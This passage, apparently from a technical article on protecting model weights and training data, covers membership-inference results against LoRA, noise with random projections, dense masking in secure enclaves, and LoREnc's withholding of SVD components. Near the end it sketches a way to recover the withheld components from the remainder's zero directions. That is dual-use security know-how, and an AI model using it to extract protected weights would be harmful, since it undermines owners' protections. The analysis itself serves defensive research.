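The difference arises because AᵀA is symmetric. Suppose G has the rows (3, 0) and (1, −1), and A is the single row (1, 2). Then GAᵀA has the rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). The inner product of the first output row with the second row of G is 3 − 6 = −3, and the inner product of the second output row with the first row of G is also −3. Symmetry makes the two equal for any A. If a different dataset would have given G the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), the inner products with the same output would be 3 and −3, so the observer can rule that dataset out without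 knowing A. A single vector has no second row to compare, so this test can't rule out any dataset.

Hu and colleagues also tested an attack on LoRA. In 2,000 trials on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the attacker had to tell whether training had included a particular record. The attack's AUC, the chance that it scores a trial with the record above one without it, was at least 0.996 at every LoRA rank from 16 to 512. Guessing would give 0.5.

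This attacker knew every other training record and could choose the disputed one. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi tested a weaker attacker on GPT-2. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA with a frozen A lowered the AUC from 0.876 to 0.614 on Enron emails and from 0.929 to 0.546 on medical papers, but only from 0.963 to 0.952 on the Penn Treebank collection of text. The LoRA models also predicted new text less well, so they may have resisted the attack partly because they had learned less. LoRA can make some attacks harder, but an owner cannot rely on it to do so.

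### Combining noise with a random projection

A random projection helps once the owner adds noise. In one version analysed by Hu and colleagues, the owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a matrix V, then multiplies by a random projection of rank r. An observer can see only the part of the difference between V and its neighbour V′ that lies in the projection's r directions, usually about r/d of the squared difference.

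Their guarantee holds for any ε and any fraction α between 0 and 1, with

δ ≤ T(ε; α‖V − V′‖²/σ²) + s(1 − I_α(r/2, (d − r)/2))

The function T gives the chance that the noisy output is more revealing than ε allows when the projection keeps a fraction α of the squared difference. The other term bounds the chance that the projection keeps more than α. In that term, s is the smaller dimension of V, and I_α is the probability that a random projection keeps at most a fraction α of the squared length of a fixed vector.

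For d = 4,096 and r = 512, α can be 0.18 with a chance of failure below one in a million. Since √0.18 is about 0.42, the owner needs about 42 per cent as much noise as without the projection. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) has a similar result for a model's intermediate numbers, where a random projection typically shrinks the difference to √(r/d) of its size, or 35 per cent here.

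This reduction in noise is useful for hiding one training record, whose effect on the weights is small. In Hu and colleagues' image-classification test, their method was more accurate than standard private training under strict privacy limits, but the advantage disappeared as the limits loosened. Hiding a whole matrix takes so much noise that even 42 per cent of it is far too much.

### Dense masks

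A host needs to multiply by the weights, so a hash or a noisy sketch doesn't help it. The most direct protection is a dense mask, which adds a secret random number to every weight. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the mask has as many entries as W, so removing it takes the TEE as much work as the original multiplication.

The table shows the work that removing various masks takes for one token and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

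| Mask | Multiplications or divisions in the TEE |
|---|---|
| Dense random numbers | 16,777,216 |
| Random numbers on 1 per cent of the weights | about 168,000 |
| Low-rank mask of rank 16 | 131,072 |
| Scaling the columns | 4,096 |
| Shuffling the columns | 0 |

Generating the dense mask from a short key would save memory but not multiplications. In floating-point arithmetic, the mask must be much larger than the weights to hide them well, but a large mask leaves less precision for the weights. In bfloat16, a mask 100 times as large as a weight could introduce a rounding error of 40 per cent of that weight. Refreshing the key would also let the host average the masks away. Whole-number arithmetic that wraps around avoids the rounding and averaging problems, but the TEE still has to do the full multiplication.

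### Withholding the most important part

*LoREnc* uses fewer resources by removing a small part of each matrix and keeping it off the device. The owner runs a singular value decomposition, subtracts the largest components (four by default) and gives the device what remains. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the four components can be stored as about 33,000 numbers, or 0.2 per cent of the original. The owner folds them into the LoRA adapters for authorised tasks and protects part of each adapter with a key held in secure hardware.

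Removing so little badly degraded the models' performance, raising GPT-2's perplexity by 120 and Llama 3's by 8,793. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Authorised users recovered almost exactly the original performance. The protection was weaker on Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, which still drew recognisable dogs and aeroplanes until the owner removed 16 pieces.

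An attacker can try to repair the damage by training the model further. The table gives the CLIP scores of Stable Diffusion after one pass through the attacker's images.

| Pieces removed | Before repair | After 10,000 images | After 100,000 images | Extra arithmetic for authorised use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.211 | 0.231 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.220 | 1.6% |
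| 64 | 0.132 | 0.169 | 0.187 | 6.4% |

*LoREnc* describes the repaired model as far below the original, but at the default setting, repairing it with 100,000 images restored about three quarters of the lost score. Removing 64 pieces limited the recovery to about 40 per cent, but made the part of the model tested on a smartphone run 28 per cent slower. Even the default setting protected the model better than NNSplitter, an older scheme that 1,000 images were enough to undo completely.

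A more targeted attack might do much better, because the gap shows where the missing pieces were. Removing the largest piece of the earlier matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), leaves the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying this remainder by (1, 1) on either side gives zero, so the missing piece must be a multiple of the matrix of ones, and the attacker has to find one number, 1.5, instead of four.

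In general, removing k pieces from a square matrix of full rank leaves k directions on each side that the remainder maps to zero. A singular value decomposition of the remainder reveals these directions, and a k × k table then determines the missing part. With the default setting, the attacker has to find 16 unknown numbers per matrix instead of 33,000. The attacker could train only those 16 and freeze everything else, which should take far fewer images than retraining the whole model. Rectangular matrices reveal less, and rounding to 16 bits might make the directions harder to identify.

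*LoREnc* claims only practical resistance to known attacks and does not test this one. The owner could probably block it by filling the gap with random pieces of a similar size, so that the remainder no longer maps anything to zero. This would raise the correction's rank from four to eight, but the extra arithmetic would still be under 1 per cent.
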